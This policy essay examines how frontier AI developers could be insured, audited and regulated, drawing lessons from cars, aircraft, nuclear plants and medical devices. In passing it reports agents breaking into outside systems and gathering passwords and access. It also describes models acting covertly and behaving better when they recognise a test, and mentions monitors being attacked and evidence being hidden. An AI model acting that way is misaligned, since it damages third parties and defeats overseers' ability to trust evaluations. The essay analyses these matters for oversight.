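An insurer sets a premium by multiplying the chance of a loss by its size and adding something for expenses and profit. It can estimate the chance and size of car losses from millions of past claims, but for a severe AI accident it has only the rule of three, which puts the chance per trial below about 3/n, with 95% confidence, after n independent trials without an accident.

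If insurers had watched 20 frontier developers for 15 years, or 300 developer-years, without seeing a $10 billion loss, the annual chance of one could still be as high as 1 percent for each developer. The fair annual premium before expenses would be $100 million at that rate, but $1 million if the true chance were one in 10,000. Insurers couldn't tell from that record which figure was closer, and the real record is much shorter than 300 developer-years.

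Insuring many customers ordinarily makes an insurer's costs predictable, but this works badly when they all rely on the same AI model. An insurer covering 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million claim in a given year, expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will almost never pay more than about $20 million. If a single flaw in a shared model causes all the claims, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer has to have $1 billion available or risk bankruptcy.

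Small AI losses don't reliably reach insurers either, since an organisation that hasn't noticed a break-in won't make a claim. Good incident reports would help, because an insurer could use them to estimate a premium from precursors, as the nuclear regulator estimates the risk of an accident. The insurer would still need some idea of how often an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face leads to something much worse.

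### Whether near misses predict disasters

A near miss is a good predictor of a disaster that would happen in the same way. The record of 2026 is therefore very informative about agents that damage outside systems while trying to finish a task. At OpenAI, 93 percent of the test problems that agents discussed on their message board came from a set that none of its models had ever solved. The trouble at AISI also arose on a very hard task, and neither AISI nor Anthropic was monitoring its tests closely enough to stop the agents in time. Developers can fix these conditions, and they have good reason to, because a more capable agent in the same position could do far more harm.

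The rate of one kind of failure can be a poor guide to the risk of another. Before an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company had taken its falling rate of ordinary injuries as a sign that its plants were safe. But slips and falls have different causes from refinery explosions. Similarly, we can learn little from the break-ins of 2026 about the chance that someone will use a model to make a biological weapon, because that depends on who wants to do so and how well the filters work.

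The reported incidents are somewhat more relevant to the fear that an AI will seek power for itself. Anthropic saw no sign in its incidents of a model pursuing a goal of its own. OpenAI's account is less comforting, since some of its agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. A fall in reported incidents next year could mean that agents are behaving better or that they have learned to hide their misbehavior.

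Developers could partly separate these explanations by planting fake misconduct in their test records and seeing how much of it their monitors catch. If the monitors catch 90 of 100 planted cases and nine real ones, there were probably about ten real cases in total. That estimate would be too low if a model could hide its misconduct better than the testers hid the planted cases.

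## Checking that a developer complies

American law requires the mounting for a lap-and-shoulder seat belt to hold while a machine pulls on each part of the belt with 3,000 pounds of force for ten seconds. Any competent laboratory can run this test, and two laboratories should get the same result. No law sets a comparable test for an AI model, so people who want to inspect developers have to decide what to look for as well as who should look.

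### How regulators check cars and aircraft

A US carmaker doesn't need the government's permission to sell a new model. The checking works like this:

1. The regulator publishes a standard, such as the one for belt mountings, and a procedure for testing it.
2. The carmaker satisfies itself that the car passes and attaches a label declaring that it meets every standard. This is self-certification.
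3. The regulator buys some new cars and pays independent laboratories to test them.
4. If a car fails, the regulator investigates and asks for the carmaker's own evidence.
5. If the car doesn't comply, the carmaker must tell the owners and fix it for free, in a recall. It may also have to pay a fine.

The regulator can test only a small share of models, so self-certification works only if failing a test is expensive. Suppose, with invented figures, that it tests one model in 20 and that a recall costs $200 million. A carmaker that skips a precaution faces an expected loss of $10 million, so it should take any precaution that costs less.

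Recalls have a mixed reputation. Mashaw and Harfst report that in some recent years the agency recalled more vehicles than the industry sold new, and they see no demonstrable effect of recalls on overall road safety. But most recalls concern defects that no standard covers, so this is a weak argument against self-certification.

Before a new aircraft can enter service, its manufacturer and the Federal Aviation Administration agree on which rules apply to the design and how to show that it meets them. The manufacturer then carries out the tests and analyses, and if the agency is satisfied, it approves the design by issuing a type certificate. The agency doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to approve work on its behalf. Self-assessment can fail badly, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX and with the internal risk models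 that banks used before the 2008 crisis.

According to CSO Online (2026), OpenAI has proposed compulsory federal evaluation of the most capable models before release, but doesn't want regulators to decide whether a model can be released. This would be like having the government test an aircraft without the power to refuse it a type certificate.

### What an AI inspector would test

Either system would need a standard to test against. The White House accord commits companies to outside assessment, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method. Two competent evaluators could reach different results for the same model because one gave it better tools or spent longer looking for a request it would wrongly accept.

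MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes arrangements in which an outside body tests a model without showing the developer the questions, so the developer can't train the model on them. This solves only part of the problem, because the outside body still has to give the model the questions.

A seat-belt mounting behaves the same way in a laboratory as on a road, but a model's behaviour depends on its instructions, its tools and how long it has been working. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that when staff began using a model trained for very long tasks, it failed in new ways that the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design better tests.

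The company was already using that model internally, which is the other awkward difference from cars. A regulator can buy a car from a dealer, and an evaluator can buy access to a public model as an ordinary customer, but not to one that the developer keeps for its own staff. METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, warned in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public release (listed in METR's *Updates*). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's released models, but covers internal use only "in some cases".

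### Models that know they are being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a model may behave better when it thinks someone is checking.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published the best-known measurement of how often models act covertly. They put models in more than 180 simulated situations where a model could, for example, hide information from a user or deliberately do badly in a test. OpenAI's o3 model acted covertly in 13 percent of cases. After the researchers trained it to read and apply rules against such behaviour, the figure fell to 0.4 percent.

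The models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation looked like a test. The researchers altered this reasoning and found that the models acted covertly less often when they thought they were being tested than when they didn't. So some of the fall to 0.4 percent may have come from the models getting better at spotting tests. Neither figure is an estimate of how often o3 deceived ordinary users, because the situations were artificial and gave the models unusual opportunities to misbehave.

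Test results can mislead evaluators if a model behaves better when it detects a test, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the runs it classifies as real and 1 percent of those it classifies as tests. If it detects 60 percent of tests, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 4.6 percent. If the next version has the same two rates but detects 95 percent of tests, they will measure about 1.5 percent. The measured rate has fallen by two-thirds, but the model behaves no better in real use.

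Developers and evaluators still treated this as an open problem in late 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic requires outside evaluators to be able to tell when a test has failed, for instance because the model only pretended to share its developer's aims. In October, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said that developers should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most sensitive security systems.

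### Volkswagen's engines

Products that recognise a test are not new. From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. In these tests, a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. When the software detected these conditions, it turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. American regulators had caught several makers of truck engines using a similar trick in 1998.

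Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess emissions by testing diesel cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, had hired them to show that diesels could be clean. In 2013 they attached portable instruments to the exhausts of three cars and drove them around California, taking one as far as Seattle. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, was mostly within the limit, so the instruments weren't just reading too high.

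Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a supposed fix, but California's regulators found that it made little difference. The company confessed in September 2015, after California and federal regulators had threatened not to approve its 2016 diesels. They could make that threat because US emissions rules, unlike the crash-safety rules, require approval before sale.

The Volkswagen emissions case shows that regulators have already faced a product that behaves better under test, but AI is harder to check in one respect. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose, so investigators could find the code and the people responsible, and the company always knew the truth. A model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to, so an honest developer may be as mistaken about its model as the regulator is, and there is no separate piece of code to remove.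 A model trained to stop mentioning tests might still recognise them.

The nearest equivalent to the drive around California would be to examine what models do in ordinary use, which is how OpenAI learned about its long-running model. But the researchers in California had two advantages that an AI inspector lacks. They could get the cars without Volkswagen's help, and they had a legal limit to compare their readings with. Records of ordinary use belong to the developer and its customers, and contain private conversations. Even Anthropic's most trusted evaluators can't see customer data, though they can look at how staff use models internally, which is probably where the most capable models do their riskiest work.

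### Who inspects AI developers

By late 2026, governments and developers had set up several kinds of inspection.

| Arrangement | Who pays the inspectors | What they can examine | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | The developer | Whether the developer complies with the law and its own safety framework | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
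| European Commission, powers since August 2026 | The Commission | Documents and the model itself, including source code if necessary | Orders to reduce risks or withdraw the model; fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Not specified | The developer's controls, monitoring and detection | A board committee has to see that the company fixes the problem |
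| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | METR takes no payment; Anthropic pays Accenture | For METR, roughly what an employee can see | METR can publish its findings |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | METR takes no payment; the others' terms differ | Models, records and staff that OpenAI has agreed to make available | Published reports, with restrictions |

California's SB 53 doesn't itself require an audit. Illinois was the first state to require annual audits. New York requires only one audit, when a developer becomes large enough for the state's law to apply, according to myMotherLode's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*.

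The Illinois audit mainly checks whether a developer keeps its own promises. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) describes it as a check on whether a developer complies with its safety framework, which the developer writes, so a company that promised little could pass easily. TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". That objection is fair for judging whether a company's precautions were adequate, but much less so for checking whether it ran the tests it had promised.

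The fines are also small. The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. The two-week delay imagined earlier cost the developer $120 million. Nobody would wait that long just to avoid the Illinois fine, though a company might worry more about its reputation or a lawsuit. The European fines are large enough to matter, and the Commission, like Volkswagen's regulators, can keep a product off the market.

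Illinois developers will choose and hire their own auditors, as Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) explains. The law requires auditors to be free of financial conflicts of interest, according to EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, but an auditor who wants to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient. Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. They reported in 2013 that these auditors routinely recorded emissions just under the limit when the true levels were higher. For some factories, the researchers chose the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more honestly, and the factories then polluted less. Illinois could copy this arrangement fairly cheaply, since its law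 will cover only a handful of companies.

Auditors also differ in how much they can reasonably claim to have checked. AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. MINT Research reports that AVERI's founding paper, which has 47 co-authors, defined four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a particular system, and the highest is continuous checking that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. Publishing the level with the result would help readers, because a finding of no serious problems means little if the auditor spent only two days looking.

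### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The companies have kept these promises to different degrees.

Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can remove narrowly defined kinds of information from METR's reports but can't veto a report, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

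Infobae says that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound somewhat better than it is, because a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

METR says in its *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for this work, although developers give it access to their models and free use of them. Accenture is less independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy directly and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the developer.

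The agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November are narrower. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would detect it. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type. Transluce, another research group, will judge how good the company's own alignment tests are. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

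The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says they have nothing like employee-level access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve the members of a team and choose which staff they meet. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but these criticisms rest largely on terms that OpenAI and the evaluators published.

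Staff may also be nervous about talking to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to a CNBC report republished as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, evaluators who rely on frank conversations with staff will have a harder time getting them.

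Even limited access can be useful. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at OpenAI, with a colleague from Redwood Research, also found some. Investigators are often short of time, however. According to Mother Jones, the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and so much material to read that it handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which it admitted had worse judgement than people. This differs from aircraft inspection, where inspectors don't normally have to rely on the same kind of technology they are inspecting.

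### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

The embedded evaluators work for research groups and a consultancy, not for competing AI developers. Nuclear power companies, by contrast, inspected one another.

After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the owners of American reactors realised that bad management at one plant could turn the public against all of them. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and by the end of the year the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. About every two years, a team of institute staff and engineers borrowed from other companies spends around two weeks at each plant watching people work, then grades the plant. The institute shares the grades with the chief executives of its member companies but not with the public, so a chief executive whose plant is badly run has to face peers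 who know about it.

Reactor owners have financial incentives as well as the wish to avoid embarrassment. The industry's mutual insurer takes the institute's evaluations into account. Since 1975, federal law has also made every owner share the cost of a serious accident at any reactor, and an owner can now owe more than $150 million for each reactor it owns. Each owner therefore has a financial interest in how carefully the others run their plants.

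The institute has also relied on the government. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. The institute then told the board of the company that owned the plant that the company's senior managers were to blame, and the top executives soon left.

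David Victor, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, wants AI companies to copy the institute. He writes in the Los Angeles Times that regulators do two jobs. They learn about new risks and teach companies how to avoid them, and they impose rules and penalties. He thinks the institute succeeded because it stuck to the first job and because the industry supplied its best experts. Having an inspector who doesn't know what to look for can be worse than having no inspector. He would start with a few big companies working in the United States and expand from there. Victor discloses that he sits on the institute's advisory board.

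He credits the institute with making reactors both safer and more productive. American reactors went from producing less than 60 percent of their maximum output in 1980 to about 90 percent in the 2000s. But the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and better-run companies later bought many of the plants, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from peer review. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) studies aviation as well as nuclear power and also concludes that voluntary bodies can use companies' expertise to reduce AI risks.

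AI developers share only some of the incentives that made peer review work. They have reason to fear that a disaster at one company would hurt them all, but they also compete for the same customers. Most electricity companies in 1979 had local monopolies, so an engineer from another state could study a plant without taking its customers. Details of how an AI company trains its models are valuable to both safety reviewers and competitors, and CNA reports that this overlap has been a main sticking point in talks with outside evaluators. To avoid this, Victor suggests hiring independent engineers instead of borrowing them from competitors. That would work, but the result would look more like a larger METR than like the nuclear institute.

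Developers also don't pay for each other's accidents. Congress could require them all to contribute when one causes a disaster. Anthropic would then have a reason to care how OpenAI runs its tests and to pay for someone to check them. The requirement would also be unfair to careful companies, unless they had the power to discipline careless ones.

The threat of government action is the hardest incentive to judge. Victor worries that the federal government can no longer intervene credibly, and that no incident so far has been serious enough to make companies regulate themselves. States may be more of a threat. In November, California sued OpenAI over what its attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI signed its agreements with evaluators the same week.

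### Safety cases

Even an excellent inspector needs a way to decide whether a model is safe enough. In British nuclear power and several other industries, the company itself has to provide a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The reviewer starts by assuming the system is unsafe and looks for flaws in the argument.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, explain how this could work for AI. A safety case has four parts, which they illustrate with an imaginary model:

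- The scope says what the system is and how people will use it. For example, anyone with a free account can use the model, and another AI flags suspicious activity to staff. The developer must write a new case once the model improves beyond an agreed margin.
- The objective says what counts as safe enough. In the example, the chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in ten million per year.
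- The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims. The simplest kind says that the model isn't capable of causing such harm, because it can't do any of the things on a list of dangerous abilities.
- The evidence supports each claim, with test results, expert opinions and forecasts of how much better the model might become with new tools.

The main attraction of requiring developers to argue that their systems are safe is that the rules don't have to name the tests. When a test stops working, the developer has to find better evidence or admit that the argument has failed. The developer also has to explain why following a checklist makes the system safe, rather than just show that it followed one.

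The numerical objective is much less convincing. By the rule of three, supporting a limit of one in ten million per year with a clean record alone would take about 30 million years. The developer therefore has to rely on its argument, which could be wrong. If the argument depends on five independent claims, each 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 77 percent. A regulator might do better to ask how likely the argument is to contain a mistake, and what would happen if it did.

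Arguments from inability also stop working as models improve. Buhl and colleagues say that once a model can do something dangerous, the developer would have to argue that its safeguards are good enough or that the model won't use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. The second argument depends heavily on how the model behaves when nobody is testing it, so evaluation awareness can undermine the evidence for it. Apollo's work at OpenAI is partly meant to find better evidence. Apollo will test models directly and also look for signs that training rewarded subversion and that models have attempted it during internal use.

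Anthropic already publishes something close to a safety case. A section of its February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that this argument relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including an internal survey of how staff used the models. METR saw some of this evidence, but other readers have to trust both organisations.

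Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little hard evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, and that critics think they can give false confidence. In 2006, for example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its recent safety case had missed the danger of fuel leaking near a hot pipe. An official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. The manufacturer wrote the case, and an independent adviser, paid by the customer, approved it without reading it properly.

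## Keeping rules current when models change every few weeks

Inspectors can enforce only the rules that exist, and rules can take a long time to write. The US government first proposed requiring airbags in July 1969, but the requirement didn't cover every new car and light truck until September 1998. An AI rule that took 29 years would be useless, but immature technology caused only part of the airbag delay, so AI rules need not take as long.

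### Twenty-nine years to an airbag rule

Airbags appealed to regulators because they protect people who don't fasten their seat belts. Albaum says the first proposals required protection in every seat and every kind of crash, without relying on seat belts. Ford and General Motors had been competing to develop airbags, but both turned against the rule and argued that neither the technology nor the factories were ready.

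| Period | What happened | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–1972 | The regulator scaled back and postponed its proposals; Ford executives complained to President Nixon in person | Immature technology and lobbying |
| December 1972 | An appeals court upheld the regulator's power to require airbags, but ruled that it had described the test dummy too loosely | A lawsuit about a technical fault |
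| 1974–1976 | After the public revolt against the seat-belt interlock, Congress gave itself a veto over airbag rules, and the Transportation Secretary chose a trial instead of a mandate | Politics |
| 1977–1981 | A new Secretary issued a rule to start with 1982 models; the Reagan administration rescinded it | Time to prepare, then politics |
| 1981–1984 | Insurers sued, won in the Supreme Court and got a new rule | Litigation |
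| 1984–1998 | Carmakers phased in automatic restraints, and a 1991 law then required airbags by name | Bargaining and time to prepare |

The regulator rescinded the rule in 1981 because it might have achieved little. Carmakers planned to comply almost entirely with automatic belts that owners could easily detach. In the 1983 *State Farm* case, the Supreme Court held that the regulator should at least have considered requiring airbags before dropping the whole standard. The Court counted about 60 official notices on the subject since 1969.

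Albaum thinks airbags were feasible by the mid-1970s, although they became widely available only in the early 1990s. By his dates, immature technology explains about the first six years of the delay, and opposition from American carmakers explains most of the rest. This may blame the carmakers slightly too much. General Motors sold barely 10,000 cars with airbags from 1974 to 1976, so nobody had much experience of them on the road. Even in 1984, the regulator assumed that airbags alone would cut front-seat deaths by 20 to 40 percent. In 2001, it found that they had cut driver deaths by 14 percent.

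The long campaign for a rule still mattered. Albaum believes airbags would probably have disappeared in the early 1980s without government support. Once drivers began to survive crashes that made the news, buyers wanted airbags and carmakers fitted them ahead of the legal timetable. European buyers then wanted them too, though no law there required airbags.

### Deaths from early airbags

An airbag has to inflate in a fraction of a second, so it can kill someone who is too close to it. By June 1998, airbags had killed 105 people in the United States, including 61 children and infants, according to figures in Albaum. Most of the older children weren't wearing seat belts, and most of the infants were in rear-facing seats, which put their heads near the dashboard. Thirty of the 40 drivers killed were women, many of them short.

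Airbags saved far more people than they killed. The regulator estimated that they had saved nearly 14,000 by January 2004. But before 1997, passenger airbags probably killed more children under 13 than they saved.

The standard made the problem harder to fix because it required cars to protect an unbelted adult dummy in a 30 mph crash into a solid barrier, which took a powerful airbag. In 1997 the regulator allowed a gentler test that weaker airbags could pass. Deaths fell sharply, partly because parents began putting children in the back seat. The regulator issued a lasting standard in May 2000, but its requirements didn't begin to apply until September 2003, ten years after the first reports of deaths from passenger airbags.

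Carmakers share some of the blame. While arguing against airbags, they warned about the risk to unrestrained children, but they withdrew the objection more than once, saying that engineers could solve the problem. When buyers wanted passenger airbags, no manufacturer withheld them because of the risk to children.

Formally, the airbag rule set a required result and left the design to manufacturers. But it defined that result for an adult, so engineers designed airbags for adults. After the 1991 law required airbags specifically, the regulator could change the test but couldn't let carmakers use something else instead.

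### Fifteen leading models in two years

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, ranks models on an index of general ability. In a table it published in 2026, the top position changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. At that pace, a rule that took two years to write would span about 15 leading models, and the airbag rule took much longer than that.

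This count makes the problem look worse than it is, because a new leader may be only slightly better than the last one. Carmakers also released new models every year, and the 1968 seat belt standard still made sense because people still sat in seats. A rule becomes obsolete when what it regulates is no longer a good guide to the danger.

Computing power could quickly become a poor guide to how much harm a model could do. Suppose the computing needed to train an equally capable model halves each year. A model that needs 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would need only 5 × 10^25 in 2028. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 would cover the model trained in 2026 but not the one trained in 2028, although both could do the same harm.

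The EU proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and planned to apply most of the high-risk duties from August 2026. It postponed them this year, and even the earliest will now start more than six and a half years after the proposal. The Act's less detailed duties for general-purpose models began on schedule.

### Broad duties first, detailed rules later

One way to keep a rule from becoming obsolete is to make it less specific. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, such as a requirement that frontier models be safe and secure. Regulators and outside bodies would closely supervise how developers meet these principles and add detailed rules as they learned more. This approach depends on regulators being able to judge whether a company's precautions are adequate before they know enough to write good detailed rules.

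One of their examples shows the danger of writing a detailed rule too early. A law could require developers to train models with human feedback, a method in which people rate answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If researchers later found that this taught models to hide their mistakes from the raters, developers would have to keep using it until the law changed.

A standard that states a result would avoid this. It might require a developer to show that its model gives a novice no significant help in making a nerve agent. The developer could use filters, remove dangerous material from the training data or restrict who can use the model, and it could switch to a better method without asking anyone. But a standard about nerve agents wouldn't help if the next model were unexpectedly good at hacking banks. A general duty to be safe would cover hacking, but the developer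 and the regulator could argue for months about what the duty required, and without close supervision the developer would decide for itself what counted as safe. Schuett and colleagues accept that principles like this cost more to enforce and give companies less certainty.

Duties on a company's process also last longer than detailed technical rules. A law could require a developer to test every version before release, record who approved it and stop if the tests found a serious ability that nobody expected. None of these duties depends on how a particular model works. But as with the Nimrod's safety case, a company can follow every step and still check for the wrong dangers.

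Officials can also leave the newest products out of their rules. On 17 April 2026, US banking regulators replaced their long-standing guidance on how banks should manage the models they use. According to *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), a paper on AI in lending, the new version excludes generative AI and AI agents, and banks still have no federal template for controlling changes to agents. The regulators said they would ask for information on the subject.

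Some rules can change faster if each accident leads directly to a better test. *The Road to Optimal Safety* (Fodouop, 2023) proposes this for self-driving cars. The cars record so much data that a regulator could reconstruct each crash in a simulator, work out which standard would have prevented it, and update the rules. In 2021 the car-safety regulator ordered companies to report such crashes, but it asked for written descriptions on a PDF form, even though a self-driving car can collect a terabyte of data in less than an hour.

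An AI developer would have to give the regulator complete records of incidents like the one at Hugging Face, so that the regulator could test every new model in the same situation. These tests could take days. They wouldn't help with new kinds of disaster, and a model might behave well because it recognised a famous incident from its training data. American courts could also slow the process down. Mashaw and Harfst find that companies' legal challenges did much to drive the car-safety regulator away from writing new standards, while judges readily supported recalls.

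Industry can write standards quickly when it wants to. In May 1999, the regulator asked carmakers for a voluntary standard to stop side airbags from injuring children, and an industry committee proposed one in little more than a year. Albaum thinks the implied threat of a mandate could make this a model for future standards, though safety campaigners objected that nobody could punish a company for ignoring the standard. Frontier developers could agree on a common test just as fast, but they would need a similar reason.

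### Approving changes before they happen

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a smaller version of the same problem with medical devices. A program that reads scans may improve with every batch of new data, but a significant change to a medical device normally needs the agency's approval. Congress addressed this in 2022 by allowing change-control plans, in which the agency approves a set of future changes together with the original product.

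FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a plan in which the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. An earlier edition, FDA (2024), says that the plan should set the pass marks in advance, and that the manufacturer should record any change that fails them and not put it into use. Departing from the plan can make the device illegal to sell.

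Manufacturers have used these plans to update products such as Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the final test, and the developers also compared the new version with the old one.

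For a frontier developer, a similar plan might cover monthly retraining on new programming examples, with agreed limits on how much the model's hacking ability could rise. Most months, the developer could release the new version as soon as it passed. That would take much less time than a government review of each version.

The plan would fail if the model gained an ability that nobody had listed. If the programming examples also made the model much better at planning laboratory experiments, it could still pass every test in the plan because none of them concerned biology. The FDA limits this problem by keeping changes within the device's intended use. An FDA official quoted by RAPS, a professional body for medical regulation specialists, described sponsors who "shoot for the moon" and try to change that use through a plan, which she advises against. But a general-purpose model has no narrow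 intended use. Its plan would also need a condition that suspended the approval whenever anyone found a serious new ability, and somebody would have to keep looking for such abilities.

Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, say that even makers of medical AI often can't foresee the changes they will want. One author works for the medical-technology company Philips. The EU AI Act already exempts changes that a company described at its first assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. A vague description would exempt almost any change.

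### When an update changes more than it should

Plans like these assume that a developer can change one part of a model's behaviour without changing the rest. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) tested this by committing to a subject, such as medicine, before training and then comparing the old and new models' answers to questions outside it. The models were much smaller than frontier models, and the questions were mostly multiple-choice.

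Updating a model in one area can change many of its answers elsewhere. When Usama and Qadir used a common low-cost method to teach a model a new subject or policy, only about 7 to 36 percent of the changed answers were in the area the update was declared to cover. An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss this. One medical update changed 9.9 percent of the answers outside medicine, but accuracy on those questions rose by only 1.1 percentage points because the new mistakes and new correct answers largely cancelled out.

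A limit on the total number of changed answers wouldn't solve the problem, because a useful update is supposed to change some. If *m* is the share of questions inside the declared area, and *a* and *b* are the shares of answers that change inside and outside it, then the total share that changes is

*ma* + (1 − *m*)*b*

A regulator therefore has to limit *b* separately. Usama and Qadir kept it low by also training the new model to copy the old one's answers on ordinary questions. They could then show, using a few hundred to a few thousand questions, that fewer than 5 percent of answers outside the declared area had changed.

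That is real progress, but a 5 percent limit can still allow more unintended changes than intended ones. In one of their policy updates, the declared area covered 8.9 percent of questions, and 23.7 percent of the answers there changed. Out of 10,000 questions, that is about 211 intended changes. If 5 percent of the other 9,110 answers also changed, there would be about 456 unintended changes, more than twice as many.

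The method didn't work for open-ended conversation, which is how most people use a chatbot. Even with the model unchanged, processing the same requests in different groups changed the substance of 11 to 21 percent of the replies. No update could pass with that much background variation. A regulator could still use the method for narrow decisions, such as whether a model refuses a dangerous request, but couldn't certify that an update left the rest of a conversation unaffected.

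Each new version therefore needs its own tests, even if the developer followed an approved method. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) makes the related point that when a model is retrained, results from one trained version don't describe the next.

### Correcting every copy at once

Software is easier to change after release than older products. By June 1998, nearly 47 million American vehicles had passenger airbags, and a better standard for new cars couldn't change any of them. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for every customer within hours, or go back to the previous version. Because mistakes are easier to undo, regulators can let developers release more products before the rules are perfect.

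Cars now share some of this advantage. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars over their driver-assistance system and sent them the fix wirelessly. If a regulator had a similar power to order recalls of AI models, a developer would have to keep an earlier version ready, tell customers what was wrong and switch them over when ordered to. A law could grant that power without listing any models or dangers, so it wouldn't need rewriting every few months. Given what Mashaw and Harfst found about judges, it might also survive court challenges better than a detailed standard.

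But a correction that reaches everyone isn't always good. Four months after Tesla's recall, the regulator opened an investigation into whether the fix was adequate, because some of the updated cars had crashed. An update can also cause harm everywhere at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. A developer can reduce that risk by updating a few customers first, but this leaves the others with the old fault for longer.

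Finding a fault often takes much longer than fixing it. OpenAI took at least six weeks to learn that its model had got into Australia's Medicare statistics. Suppose a faulty agent breaks into one outside system a day, and the developer takes six weeks to notice and another day to replace it. The agent will have broken into 43 systems, and replacing it instantly would have prevented only one of those break-ins.

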